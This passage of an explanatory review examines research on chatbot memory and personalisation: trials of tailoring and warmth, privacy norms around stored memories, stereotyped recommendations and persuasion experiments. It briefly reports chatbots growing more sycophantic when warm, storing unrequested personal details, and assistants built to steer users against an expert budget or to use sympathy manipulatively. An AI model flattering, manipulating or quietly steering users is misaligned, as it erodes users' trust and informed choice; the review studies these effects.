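For creepiness, the p-value was 0.150, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 15% of the time if memory made no difference. When Akbulut and colleagues adjusted for how often people used chatbots outside the study, the p-value fell to 0.098, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. The trial therefore gives no good evidence that tailoring made people either more or less uncomfortable.

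### Why advice was less welcome on the first day

The groups differed most clearly on the first day, when they were asked whether they would act on the chatbot's advice. On a seven-point scale, the memory group scored 0.34 points lower than the control group (d = −0.35), and the profile group scored 0.39 points lower (d = −0.41).

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this may be reactance, because a chatbot that seems to know someone before they have any rapport can feel presumptuous. That could be true of the profile group, but the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember that day. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the groups' different instructions may explain the result.

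Under the published instructions, the control chatbot had to give "helpful and specific responses". The tailored chatbots also had to keep generic replies rare, vary the personal details they used, and make the tailoring subtle.

The groups' instructions also differed in a way unrelated to tailoring. Those for the tailored groups end by telling the chatbot to match the user's emotional intensity and avoid catastrophising, and those for the control group don't include this. Akbulut and colleagues added guidance of this kind after a pilot in which the chatbot heightened the emotion of conversations, and they report changing the instructions for every group. If the published instructions are the ones they used, the control chatbot was freer to dramatise people's problems, and some people may find dramatic advice more compelling.

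Comparing the two tailored groups with each other on that first day is a better test of the information's effect. Their chatbots had almost the same instructions, but only the profile group's chatbot had information about the user. The groups' willingness to follow advice differed by 0.05 points, well within the margin of error. So most of the first-day drop probably came from the instructions, and little of it from the chatbot having information about the user.

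The later sessions do not support the reactance explanation. The researchers write that the gap had narrowed considerably by the final day, but their estimates imply it roughly halved to about 0.19 points in the profile group and shrank only to about 0.26 in the memory group. A lasting difference in instructions would produce a lasting gap. People in the tailored groups also rated the chatbot's behaviour on the first day about as appropriate as the control group did, which would be surprising if they had found it intrusive.

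### Four weeks with memory on or off

Five days may not be long enough for memory to matter. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 adults, chosen to resemble the British population, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot with or without access to their previous chats, and to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British political issues.

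The trial was mainly designed to vary how "relationship-seeking" the chatbot was. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had experiences and takes an interest in the user, while a relationship-avoiding one is formal and impersonal. Kirk and colleagues avoided setting the style through the chatbot's instructions because users can talk a chatbot out of them. In their tests, asking a chatbot with such instructions to act more like a tool cut its relationship-seeking score by about four points on a ten-point scale.

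They therefore changed the style inside the model, Meta's Llama 3.1. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another list, called a steering vector, which makes replies warmer when added to the model's own numbers and cooler when subtracted. They produced five versions of the chatbot, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), by adding or subtracting all, half or none of the vector. In tests at the stronger settings of −1.5 and +1.5, asking the model to change its manner hardly changed its scores, whereas the unsteered model, at 0, could be swayed about as easily as the chatbots that got their style from instructions.

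The table compares the effects of a warm style and of memory on ratings from 0 to 100. The style column compares the two warm versions with the two cool ones.

| Rating | Warm rather than cool style | Memory rather than none |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | No significant effect |
| Likeable | +5.4 | No significant effect |
| Helpful | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| More a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +3.0 |
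| AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +4.5 |

Memory had no detectable effect on the ratings of appeal (the first three rows), although people had up to twenty conversations to benefit from it.

Memory had inconsistent effects on attachment. Kirk and colleagues measured four aspects of attachment each week: how sad people felt when conversations ended, how well they felt the chatbot understood them, how much they relied on it, and how comfortable they were disclosing things. A warm style raised all four, by amounts ranging from about 2.5 points for disclosure to 10.3 for feeling understood. The researchers write that memory improved "some markers of relational health over time" but had no effect on most measures. They do not name the markers in their discussion, so the finding is only modest support for tailoring.

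People whose chatbot remembered them rated it about three points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend (margin of error 0.5 to 5.5). Memory seems to have made the chatbot feel a little more like a person without making it more enjoyable or useful to talk to. A warm style had nearly five times as large an effect, but most people still saw the chatbot as more of a tool.

Engagement, attachment and the sense of friendship all peaked at a moderate warmth setting of +0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people can feel with a robot that looks almost human. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model corresponded to a setting of about +0.3, not far from the most appealing level.

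Warmth also made the model more sycophantic without making it more helpful. This suggests that how close people feel to a warm chatbot is a poor guide to the quality of its advice.

### When warmth passes for tailoring

Users find it hard to tell a chatbot's style from tailoring. In the four-week trial, 83.6% of people whose chatbot had memory thought it was personalised, but so did 33.0% of those whose chatbot had none. People also rated the warm versions as more personalised, by about nine points out of 100, even when the chatbot had no access to past conversations. Kirk and colleagues call this an illusion of personalisation. It is another possible explanation for the link surveys find between felt personalisation and trust, since some respondents may have been describing a chatbot that was merely friendly.

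One experiment suggests that closeness can develop without chatbot memory or tailoring. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 people take part in a text version of the "Fast Friends" procedure, in which partners answer a series of increasingly personal questions. The partner's answers came from either a person or a language model, and all were prepared in advance, so none were tailored to the participant. In the more personal conversations, the model's answers produced more closeness than the human ones, apparently because they disclosed more. This happened only when participants believed a person had written the answers, so the result may not apply when people know they are talking to a chatbot.

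Familiarity can also make a chatbot's memory seem better. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 students who talked to a voice assistant for about five minutes a day over ten days. The assistant used the same memory system for everyone and opened each session after the first by referring to an earlier one. Yet students rated its memory higher after sessions in which they had felt more familiar with it or enjoyed talking to it more. This fits the idea that feeling remembered is partly a result of rapport, although one of the two statements in the memory rating was that the assistant "understands me", which overlaps with liking it.

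### How sure is the effect of repeated use?

The evidence that tailoring adds little is stronger than the evidence that repeated use builds rapport. Both trials assigned tailoring at random, but neither did so for the number of conversations. In the DeepMind trial, everyone had five sessions, so the rise in closeness could partly reflect the changing topics or people getting used to the questions. The researchers also analysed only those who finished, who may have been the people most inclined to enjoy the sessions.

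Kirk and colleagues ran a second study, in which 1,506 people from the same pool had one conversation and answered questions a month later. At the end of each study, participants could choose to say goodbye to the chatbot. Of those who had talked to it daily for a month, 43.9% did so, compared with 28.0% of those who had talked to it once. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so the samples may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that daily contact had some effect.

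The results of four weeks of daily contact are less encouraging than the five-day results. People's sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, while their sadness at ending conversations rose by 1.9 points a week, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cool ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, as people tired a little of the warm chatbots and grew to like the cool ones. Worryingly, about 23% of participants liked the chatbot less over time while feeling sadder to leave it.

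The two trials don't necessarily contradict each other. Kirk and colleagues measured attachment weekly, so they could have missed a rise during the first few days, and feeling understood is not the same as feeling close. Together, the trials suggest that repeated use changes the relationship without steadily improving it. People may form a habit of using the chatbot, and miss it when they no longer have it, without feeling better understood.

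### What defenders of tailoring can reply

Perhaps the tailoring in these trials was too limited. The DeepMind chatbots had at most a questionnaire profile or notes from four sessions, while a commercial assistant may have years of chats, emails and photos. The researchers also told their chatbots not to reveal that they had this information, so the chatbots couldn't show attention in the most obvious way, such as by asking how a difficult conversation went. And the control chatbot could still use everything the person had typed that day. In a 20-minute conversation about a friend who never listens, the most useful information is about the friend, and all three chatbots had it. The trials therefore compare a chatbot that tailors its replies to the current conversation with chatbots that also use other information about the person. They can't show how people would react to a chatbot that ignored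 what they had just said.

This is a good reason not to extend the results to every kind of tailoring. But the trials did test the companies' main claim for memory, that carrying information between conversations makes an assistant better. People noticed the difference, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot or find it more useful.

The set topics are a more serious problem. Memory helps most when someone returns to unfinished business, such as a job search or a long illness, and doesn't have to explain it again. In the DeepMind trial, the topic changed every day, so what the chatbot remembered from Monday might be of little use on Tuesday. In the four-week trial, many people were discussing politics, where remembering their personal history matters less. Kirk and colleagues report the average effect of memory across both kinds of conversation, and they don't test in their main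 statistical model whether it helped more with personal topics. If it helped only there, the average would understate the benefit for those topics. The subject did affect reliance on the chatbot, which was 8.6 points higher among people who discussed emotional topics than among those who discussed politics. That difference was larger than the one between warm and cool styles.

Defenders can also argue that the benefits of memory arrive late and indirectly. In Sumida and colleagues' study, students who felt well remembered in one session were more comfortable disclosing things in the next, and that comfort was associated with greater enjoyment. The faster rise in disclosures in the DeepMind memory group could be the first step of the same process. But all of the students had a chatbot with memory, so that study cannot show that memory started the process. In the four-week trial, twenty sessions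 were not enough for any benefit to show in people's ratings of appeal. A benefit could still take months to appear, and neither trial lasted long enough to test that.

Neither trial measured trust in full. The researchers asked about competence, helpfulness and willingness to follow advice, but not about whether people thought the chatbot was honest or felt secure relying on it. In the Basel study of imagined conversations, tailoring raised some of these beliefs but not others, so it could have had effects in the trials that the researchers did not measure.

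The trials could also have missed small effects, especially the DeepMind trial. The four-week trial was more sensitive and, judging by its margins of error, would probably have detected a change of about three points out of 100 in how engaging people found a chatbot with memory. A smaller benefit might still matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users, but it would be well below the 7.4 points that came from changing the chatbot's manner.

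## The case that being known makes users uneasy

A patient may be reassured when a doctor mentions last winter's pneumonia, but if a supermarket cashier mentioned it, the patient would want to know how the cashier knew. Some critics of personalised chatbots think tailoring often works like the cashier's remark. A tailored reply shows users that the system keeps information about them, and they may start to wonder what else it keeps and who can see it. If so, tailoring could damage the trust people already had.

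### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, explains why the doctor and the cashier seem so different. According to the theory, the norms of the setting in which a person shares information still apply when it is passed on, and breaking them violates the person's privacy, even if the information was never secret. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists five features of an information flow: the kind of information, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, and the conditions attached, such as consent or confidentiality. With the cashier, the recipient is new and a condition has been broken.

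A chatbot can also use information from earlier chats where the user doesn't expect it. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes uploading a photo of a dog and asking ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. ChatGPT also added a large "Half Moon Bay" sign in the background. When Willison asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign suited the scene and that Willison had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. Willison had named the town in chats about things like restaurants and local elections, but did not want it in the picture.

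The theory fits this example only loosely, because the sender and recipient stayed the same and only the conversation changed. It counts as a violation only if people think of their chats as separate settings. Garimella argues in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* that they do, and that memory carries details between those settings regardless. For example, a detail that someone shares while asking for dinner ideas can affect the help they later get with work or money.

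Tran and colleagues tested the theory on 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Each rated 30 short scenarios in which an organisation received their ChatGPT conversations, with details such as the recipient and the purpose varied at random. The theory suggests that people should object less to a hospital than to a big technology company, and less to research than to advertising, but neither the recipient nor the purpose had a detectable effect. People objected less when they had consented, or when someone had anonymised the data or removed identifying details. The scenarios all involved outsiders, so the study didn't test how people feel when a chatbot brings up their own information with them.

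### The personalisation–privacy paradox

Tailored answers require personal information, so people may want the answers but dislike a chatbot having the information. Researchers call this the personalisation–privacy paradox. For example, someone who takes several medicines may want a chatbot to consider them whenever it answers a question about a headache, but still be disturbed to find a list of their drugs in its memory. The related privacy paradox is that people say they care about privacy but readily give their information away.

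In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% of participants considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. On average, they were unwilling to give a chatbot access to their email, search history or device, even in return for better tailoring or a subscription worth $200 a month. These answers are fairly consistent. Someone who describes a rash to ChatGPT chooses what to reveal and gets advice about the rash, whereas connecting an email account reveals years of messages for a benefit that is harder to foresee.

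Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, in *Personalization in Practice*, tested whether a small payment would make people more likely to share what their chatbot had saved about them. In April and May 2025, they had 800 people in the United States paste 13 standard questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts and send back the replies. They also invited the 400 ChatGPT users to upload their saved memories, and offered a random half an extra $0.40 for doing so. Some of the shared memories included detailed health histories, illegal drug use, and information about friends and their children.

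Among people who had any saved memories, 25 of 118 (21%) shared them when they weren't offered extra payment, compared with 53 of 120 (44%) when they were. Because the researchers assigned the offer at random, the payment almost certainly caused the difference. People's concern for privacy could still have been sincere, since more than half of those offered the money refused it, and those who accepted may have had little in their memories that they minded sharing. Many participants also dropped out of a pilot in which sharing was compulsory.

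### When ChatGPT began using people's names

In April 2025, some users noticed that ChatGPT was calling them by name, although they had never told it their names. NDTV's *ChatGPT's "Creepy" Behaviour Irks Users* quotes one developer's reaction: "Insanely creepy. I hate it." Another user complained that ChatGPT wrote things like "Daniel is working through XYZ" when the chatbot itself was doing the work.

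Many users blamed the memory update that OpenAI had released the week before. But the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reported that some users said it happened even with memory switched off, and that OpenAI had not yet replied to a request for comment. The names may have come from users' accounts, judging by a profile that Willison got ChatGPT to print out the following month. It included a note that the user had not said what they preferred to be called, "but the name on their account is Simon Willison". This may not explain every case, because Willison's method worked only with the chat history setting turned on.

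If the names came from people's accounts, contextual integrity explains the complaints well. People give their name when they open an account, and don't expect it to turn up in a discussion of their code. The name also reminded users that ChatGPT had information about them, without improving the answers.

In the Basel study, however, people had a better opinion of an imaginary chatbot that used names and referred to past conversations. They were reading prepared examples, so they had no reason to ask how the chatbot had learned their name. People may like a chatbot using their name if they know why it has it, but neither the study nor the complaints can show whether this is true.

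Users can't reliably find out what information a chatbot has about them by asking it. Wang and colleagues had participants ask whether it knew their name. Of the 251 ChatGPT users who had put their name in their custom instructions, 97 got the answer that it did not. Of the 149 who had not, 36 got a name anyway, and 15 of those names were wrong.

### Finding out what a chatbot has stored

Many people don't know that a chatbot saves information about them. In the field study by Wang and colleagues, 68% of the ChatGPT users had not known that saved memories existed. Even among those who had some, 55% had not known. After looking at their memories, 23% wanted to edit them for privacy reasons and another 36% said they might.

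Even then, 91% said they would use memory in future. By the end of the study, after seeing the replies to the 13 questions, only 26% wanted to keep personalisation on. The figure for Gemini, which drew on people's search history, fell from 92% to 27%.

These are the largest changes in the evidence for unease, but they are hard to interpret. The study had no comparison group that asked the same questions without personalisation. The researchers had also told everyone to turn personalisation on, so some people may simply have wanted their old settings back. Others may have found the tailored answers disappointing rather than intrusive.

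Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users and found that most had "negative expectancy violations" when they learned what it remembered about them, meaning that it wasn't what they expected and they disliked the difference. They thought ChatGPT's memory differed from a person's because it seemed never to forget, was more detailed and accurate, and had no emotions. For example, a chatbot may still have a precise note about a divorce you mentioned two years ago, which a friend would probably remember vaguely and with some sympathy.

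The same interviewees thought memory could help build a relationship with ChatGPT, as it does between people. They also wanted to see and control more of what it stored. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these reactions are, but they show that the same person can value being remembered and dislike finding out how much a chatbot has kept.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied what ChatGPT stores by analysing data that 80 regular users had requested from OpenAI under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated for research. Sixty-five of the users had saved memories, 2,050 in all.

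| What the researchers looked for | Share of memories | People with at least one, out of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit request to remember | 96% | Not given |
| Personal data | 28% | 59 |
| Special-category data, such as health, religion or politics | 7% | 35 |
| Psychological information, such as desires or emotions | 52% | 63 |

About 7% of the memories contained sensitive information, meaning the GDPR's special categories of data, and most of these (61%) concerned health. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes 28% as sensitive, but that figure counts personal data under the GDPR, which can be a name alone. The psychological category is also very broad. One memory recorded a user's fear of failure in making career decisions, but 73% of the memories in this category involved desires, which include ordinary preferences.

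The true share of sensitive memories could be quite different from 7%, because a language model, GPT-4o, did the labelling. On a sample of 100 memories, its labels for the two legal categories matched human annotators' labels only 74% of the time on average, while the humans agreed with each other 88% of the time.

The 96% figure is better supported. Dash and colleagues counted a memory as requested if the user's message included a phrase like "remember" or "add to memory", so they could have missed requests that were phrased differently or written in other languages. But Garimella, who used a language model to label 12,112 memories from 766 people, found that 99.4% showed no sign of a request.

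An unrequested memory can still be welcome. A vegetarian, for example, may be glad to mention their diet only once. About 65% of the memories in Garimella's informal analysis contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. But 23 memories contained medical records, some with drug names and doses, and one contained a student's database username and password.

Another 5.8% identified people other than the user, such as children, former partners and coworkers. Contextual integrity applies more clearly to these memories than to Willison's sign. If a friend tells you about an illness in confidence and you ask ChatGPT how to support them, the information reaches a recipient the friend didn't choose.

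Both analyses covered the short notes that ChatGPT used to save, not the newer background process, which routinely saves memories users didn't request. They found plenty that could surprise users, but they measured only what ChatGPT had stored, not how people felt about it.

### Inferences about the user

People may find it worse when a chatbot draws conclusions about them than when it repeats what they said. They never told the chatbot these things, and they may not recognise themselves in them. The clearest example is the Bing users who objected to the conclusion "Has narcissistic tendencies", although this account comes from one person's recollection.

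Most of ChatGPT's saved memories restated what the person had written. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o check each memory against the person's messages. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see.

The inferences could be ordinary. One person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), a journalist describes asking once for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and ChatGPT then remembered a dislike of lentils. Mistakes like these would do little harm, but a similar mistake would be more upsetting if a user asked about depression on behalf of a friend and the chatbot later treated the user as depressed.

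Users may also feel watched by a chatbot that has inferred nothing about them. *Personalization Double Binds*, a later version of the paper by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, reports that in their field study ChatGPT recommended Grindr, a dating app mainly for queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT had guessed at people's sexuality or was just listing well-known apps, and a user who received the recommendation could not tell either.

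### Sensitive subjects

If being known makes people uneasy, they should want less tailoring when the subject is private. Wang and colleagues ran a separate survey of 1,200 people in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each person saw 20 questions from a set of 60 and said whether they would want a chatbot to tailor its answer using information it already had or had inferred about them.

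People most often wanted tailoring for "What should I make for dinner tonight?" (66%) and for a question about how to describe their strengths and weaknesses in a job interview (63%). They wanted it least for two questions about computer code (21% each). The table shows averages for some of the subjects.

| Subject | Share of answers in favour of tailoring |
|---|---|
| Travel | 56.5% |
| Employment | 52.6% |
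| Relationships | 49.4% |
| Health | 41.1% |
| Legal | 31.1% |
| Technology | 29.7% |

Whether the best answer depends on who is asking seems to explain this order better than privacy does. People wanted tailoring for 47.7% of subjective questions and 33.8% of objective ones. They were also much more likely to want tailored answers about relationships than about technology, even though relationships are more private. However, each topic was represented by a specific question, so the health figure might have been lower if the questions had been about more embarrassing conditions.

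People also disagreed about where chatbots should tailor their responses. When Wang and colleagues asked them to write instructions for a chatbot, 22% said not to personalise work topics, while 9% wanted personalisation only for work. Only 34 people always wanted it, and seven never did. Many instructions were too vague to follow, such as "Personalize where a unique response is required", so a company trying to respect its users' wishes would have trouble working them out.

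### What people want and what they get

Seven questions appeared in both the survey and the field study, so the researchers could compare the tailoring people wanted with what their own chatbots gave them. Each question asked for five recommendations, such as films or restaurants. The researchers measured tailoring as the average share of a person's recommendations that fell outside the five most common answers. The score would be 0% if everyone got the same five films, and 60% if each of the five most common films appeared in 40% of people's lists.

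By this measure, the chatbots generally tailored more than people wanted, though too little for cuisines and dating apps. Of 387 ChatGPT users who got an answer about cuisines, 378 had both Italian and Mexican on their list, while four had Ethiopian and three had Chinese. Only 14 of 77 queer ChatGPT users got a dating app aimed at queer people.

The evidence of too little tailoring is stronger than the evidence of too much. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same person could ask for films twice and get different lists. Varied answers don't prove tailoring, especially with thousands of films to choose from. It's also unclear how to compare the percentage of people who want tailoring with the percentage of recommendations that are unusual. But when a chatbot recommends the same two cuisines to nearly everyone, it can't be making much use of the information it has about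 them.

### Stereotyped or generic

If a chatbot's usual suggestions suit a young White man, other people may need to say who they are to get useful answers, and then risk getting stereotyped ones. For example, a Black user who asks for haircut ideas may get styles that don't suit their hair, but if they mention their race, they may get a cliché. Wang and colleagues call this the personalisation double bind, adapting the philosopher Sukaina Hirji's idea of choices in which every option contributes to a person's oppression.

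The survey asked people to rate their worry about each problem from 0 to 10.

| Group | Worry about generic answers | Worry about stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|
| Black participants | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| White participants | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Women | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Men | 5.3 | 3.6 |

Black participants worried more than White participants about both problems, and women worried more than men. The groups that worried more about stereotypes were also more likely to want a chatbot to take account of their race or gender. Black participants wanted answers based on race for 16.7% of questions, compared with 11.1% for White participants, and women wanted answers based on gender for 23.0%, compared with 19.9% for men.

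The chatbot's apparent race also affected how much tailoring people wanted. Some participants saw a chatbot with the face of a White woman called Kate, some saw a Black woman called Imani, and the rest saw no face. People wanted tailoring for 43.5% of questions with Kate and 40.6% with Imani. Black participants wanted more tailoring by race from Kate, and White participants wanted more of it from Imani. The researchers suggest that people may take the face as a sign of whom the chatbot is for, and ask for adjustments if it doesn't seem meant for them.

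Stereotyping was rarer in the field study than people feared, and most differences between groups were not statistically significant. Both chatbots recommended different haircuts to men and women, and Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighbourhoods. There was preliminary evidence that the cards it suggested to men had slightly higher fees. The differences in cards and neighbourhoods could matter legally, because US law restricts discrimination in advertising for credit and housing.

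The results were very different when the researchers told the models a person's identity outright. After a prompt like "Keep in mind that I am Black", GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* to every Black user and 6% of White users. In the field study, the same model recommended it to only one of the 400 ChatGPT users. The researchers conclude that artificial prompts exaggerate how much real chatbots stereotype. That is right for people who never mention their race, but someone who mentions it to avoid generic answers is doing much the same as the artificial prompt, so the double bind may be worst for people who try hardest to escape it.

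### How common is the unease?

The complaints about ChatGPT using people's names show that tailoring can disturb people, but not that it usually does. According to dev.ua, there were dozens of complaints on X when ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users. Most people who dislike something never post about it, and those who enjoyed hearing their name had little reason to post either, so the number of complaints can't be used to estimate the share of users who were disturbed.

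People's settings are also a poor guide to how they feel about personalisation. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, the groups differed in how much they worried about stereotypes, but more than half of every group would have turned on each type of personalisation. Someone may leave memory on because they find it useful, even if they dislike it, or because they don't know it exists.

A randomised trial avoids these problems, and the DeepMind trial found no significant rise in creepiness with either kind of tailoring. This result is more challenging for critics because Akbulut and colleagues presented the personal questionnaire as an eligibility check, then used the answers to shape one group's relationship advice. According to contextual integrity, this kind of reuse should bother people.

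Critics can reply that the trial left out the strongest triggers for unease. The memory group's chatbot could bring up what people had told it earlier in the week, but not something they had confessed months or years before. Participants had also agreed to take part in a study. The result is good evidence that this kind of tailoring doesn't make people much more uncomfortable over five days, but weak evidence about how they react when a chatbot brings up something they had forgotten telling it. An average could also hide a few people who felt strongly. A better test would give everyone the same tailored reply and randomly vary whether they expected the chatbot to have the information.

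The kind of chatbot probably also matters. In interviews for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), many users told their AI companions more over time, partly because the companions were friendly and seemed to remember them. Some deleted conversations to control what their companion "knew". One participant was more careful with ChatGPT, which they saw as a "very intelligent box" for information. Companion users can still object to a memory that comes up at the wrong moment, as the interviews in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) show, but many want to be known. They may hope for remarks from a companion that would seem intrusive from a search tool.

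## Tailored advice that feels like pressure

A shopper may be glad that a chatbot has their shoe size and budget, and still resent it for pushing the most expensive pair. The shopper objects to being steered, not to a loss of privacy, because they gave the information willingly. Deleting stored information might reassure someone uneasy about what a chatbot keeps, but it would not help here, since a chatbot can push a product on a person it has no information about.

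### Reactance and persuasion knowledge

Reactance is the resistance people show when they feel their freedom to choose is under threat. The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the idea in 1966. Someone who is told they must buy the blue coat may start to prefer the red one, or leave the shop, even if the blue coat would have suited them better.

According to the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994, people learn over the years how salespeople work, and they discount a message once they notice an intent to persuade. "That colour really suits you" means less from a shop assistant on commission than from a friend. Discounting leaves people unpersuaded, whereas reactance can make them want to do the opposite. Both depend on people noticing that someone is trying to influence them.

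White, Zahay and colleagues (2008) found in *Getting Too Personal* that highly personalised marketing emails could put recipients off when the sender did not explain why the offer suited them. This happened mainly when recipients saw little use in the service. A chatbot that mentions a user's job for no obvious reason could have the same effect.

### The flood-budget experiment

Yazan and colleagues' flood-budget experiment tested whether tailoring makes an assistant more persuasive. Participants decided whether to approve the experts' budget for an invented city, which would leave less money for other public services, and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then asked an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a set of suggested questions, and it used pre-written arguments to suggest that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, participants made the decision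 and rated their confidence again, with a bigger fall in confidence indicating a more persuasive assistant.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the assistant. Every version answered in one sentence, added three bullet points, and ended by encouraging the participant to reconsider the budget. The contextualised versions also brought in the participant's background, and the warm versions praised the question and added emojis. This 2 × 2 design includes every combination of the two features, which shows whether the effect of one depends on the other.

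| Assistant | Average fall in confidence | Approvers who then rejected the budget | Honesty and integrity, out of 7 | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11.5 | 60% | 5.09 | 98 |
| Contextualised only | 4.4 | 54% | 4.80 | 119 |
| Warm only | 4.0 | 58% | 4.87 | 98 |
| Contextualised and warm | 8.2 | 56% | 4.79 | 119 |

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. After adjustment for differences between participants, contextualisation alone reduced persuasion by 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 14.2), and warmth alone reduced it by 7.7 points, with a similar interval. The assistant with both features was 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, but that difference was not statistically significant.

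The effect of contextualisation depended on the assistant's tone. Yazan and colleagues found that it reduced persuasion when the assistant was neutral but had no significant effect when the assistant was warm. Averaged over both tones, it reduced persuasion by 1.7 points, which could easily be chance.

Neither feature detectably changed participants' trust or their decisions. In every group, more than half of those who first approved the budget later rejected it, while only 11 of the 116 people who first rejected it switched to approving it. However, each group had only about 70 initial approvers, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups is around 16 percentage points. The study could therefore have missed a sizeable effect of contextualisation on decisions.

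The effects on confidence are also less certain than they look. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a standardised effect of 0.20, but the separate effects of contextualisation and warmth were both about 0.15. Significant effects smaller than a study was designed to detect are often weaker when the study is repeated.

### Did the tailoring look like salesmanship?

Yazan and colleagues draw one of their explanations from the persuasion knowledge model. When an assistant brings a nurse's job into an explanation of flood budgets, the nurse may wonder why it is trying so hard. Consistent with this, ratings of honesty and integrity were highest for the plain assistant, although the differences were not significant.

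The assistant that had both features doesn't fit this explanation. It praised people's questions, added emojis and brought up their jobs or hobbies, so it should have seemed the most like a salesperson and persuaded people least. Instead, it did about as well as the plain assistant. Participants who used the contextualised versions also had less reason to be suspicious than most chatbot users, because the consent form had told them the assistant would use their occupation and hobbies.

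The extra words may have mattered more. Contextualised answers were about 21 words longer, and the added material about nursing or football was irrelevant to flood defences. Irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information, which psychologists call the dilution effect. A participant who has just read an analogy about goalkeepers may remember less of the argument about the budget.

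When the researchers controlled for answer length, the estimated effect of contextualisation alone shrank by about a third and was no longer statistically significant. When they controlled for readability instead, neither contextualisation nor warmth had a statistically significant separate effect. Contextualised and warm answers were easier to read than plain ones.

That does not prove that length or readability was responsible. Contextualisation nearly always made answers longer and easier to read, so the effects of all three are hard to separate, and neither length nor readability independently predicted persuasion. Length also can't explain why contextualisation hurt only the neutral assistant, because it added the same number of words to the warm assistant's answers. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references may suit a friendly assistant but seem out of place coming from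 a formal one.

No one asked the participants whether they felt pressured or thought the assistant was trying to manipulate them, so reactance is only one possible explanation, as it is for the lower willingness to follow advice on the first day of the DeepMind trial. A better test would include those questions and add neutral material to the plain answers so that all four versions were the same length.

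### Do personalised arguments persuade more?

If people usually saw tailoring as salesmanship, personalised arguments should be less persuasive than generic ones. Most of the research on this concerns politics, and Yazan and colleagues describe its findings as conflicting.

The most striking result in favour of personalisation comes from a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had personal information about the people it was debating. This held for people with weak or moderate opinions, but not for those with strong ones. However, GPT-4's advantage over humans does not show that the personal information helped, because language models can match human persuaders without it. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories. All of those conversations were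 personalised, so this study also cannot show what personalisation added.

Larger tests with an untailored comparison have been less favourable to personalisation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) studied about 77,000 people and found that personalisation did little to make a chatbot more persuasive. Arguments containing a lot of information worked better. This fits the dilution explanation, because a sentence about the user's hobby takes up space that could have been used for evidence. The follow-up experiment by Hause Lin's team, which added an unpersonalised group, found no significant benefit from personalisation.

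The type of tailoring probably matters. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argue that a message tailored to a characteristic will persuade people only if that characteristic matters to them. An accountant who thinks of accountancy as just a job has little reason to care about an accounting analogy. Teeny and Matz recommend tailoring to personality or moral values instead of demographic details.

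Tailoring the substance of advice looks more promising than tailoring its framing. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mingzhe Yang and colleagues, in which explanations that matched people's own criteria for a decision made them more likely to agree with an AI's advice in two of three tasks. For example, "this one is ten minutes from your office" gives someone who chooses flats mainly by commuting time a real reason to pick one, while "as a nurse, you'll love this one" does not. People are also less likely to notice tailored substance as pressure, because it looks like good advice and often is.

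### Sympathy instead of help

Some users say they have felt manipulated by a chatbot's sympathy, rather than by its use of their background. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people in the United States who had found a chatbot empathetic at least once. They recruited the participants in the summer of 2025, and the study came out in October 2026.

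A few participants (five at most) were suspicious of empathy that followed a failed task. One complained that the chatbot responded to their irritation but not to the problem they had raised. Another said, "I felt they tried to manipulate me a little", and became less willing to open up.

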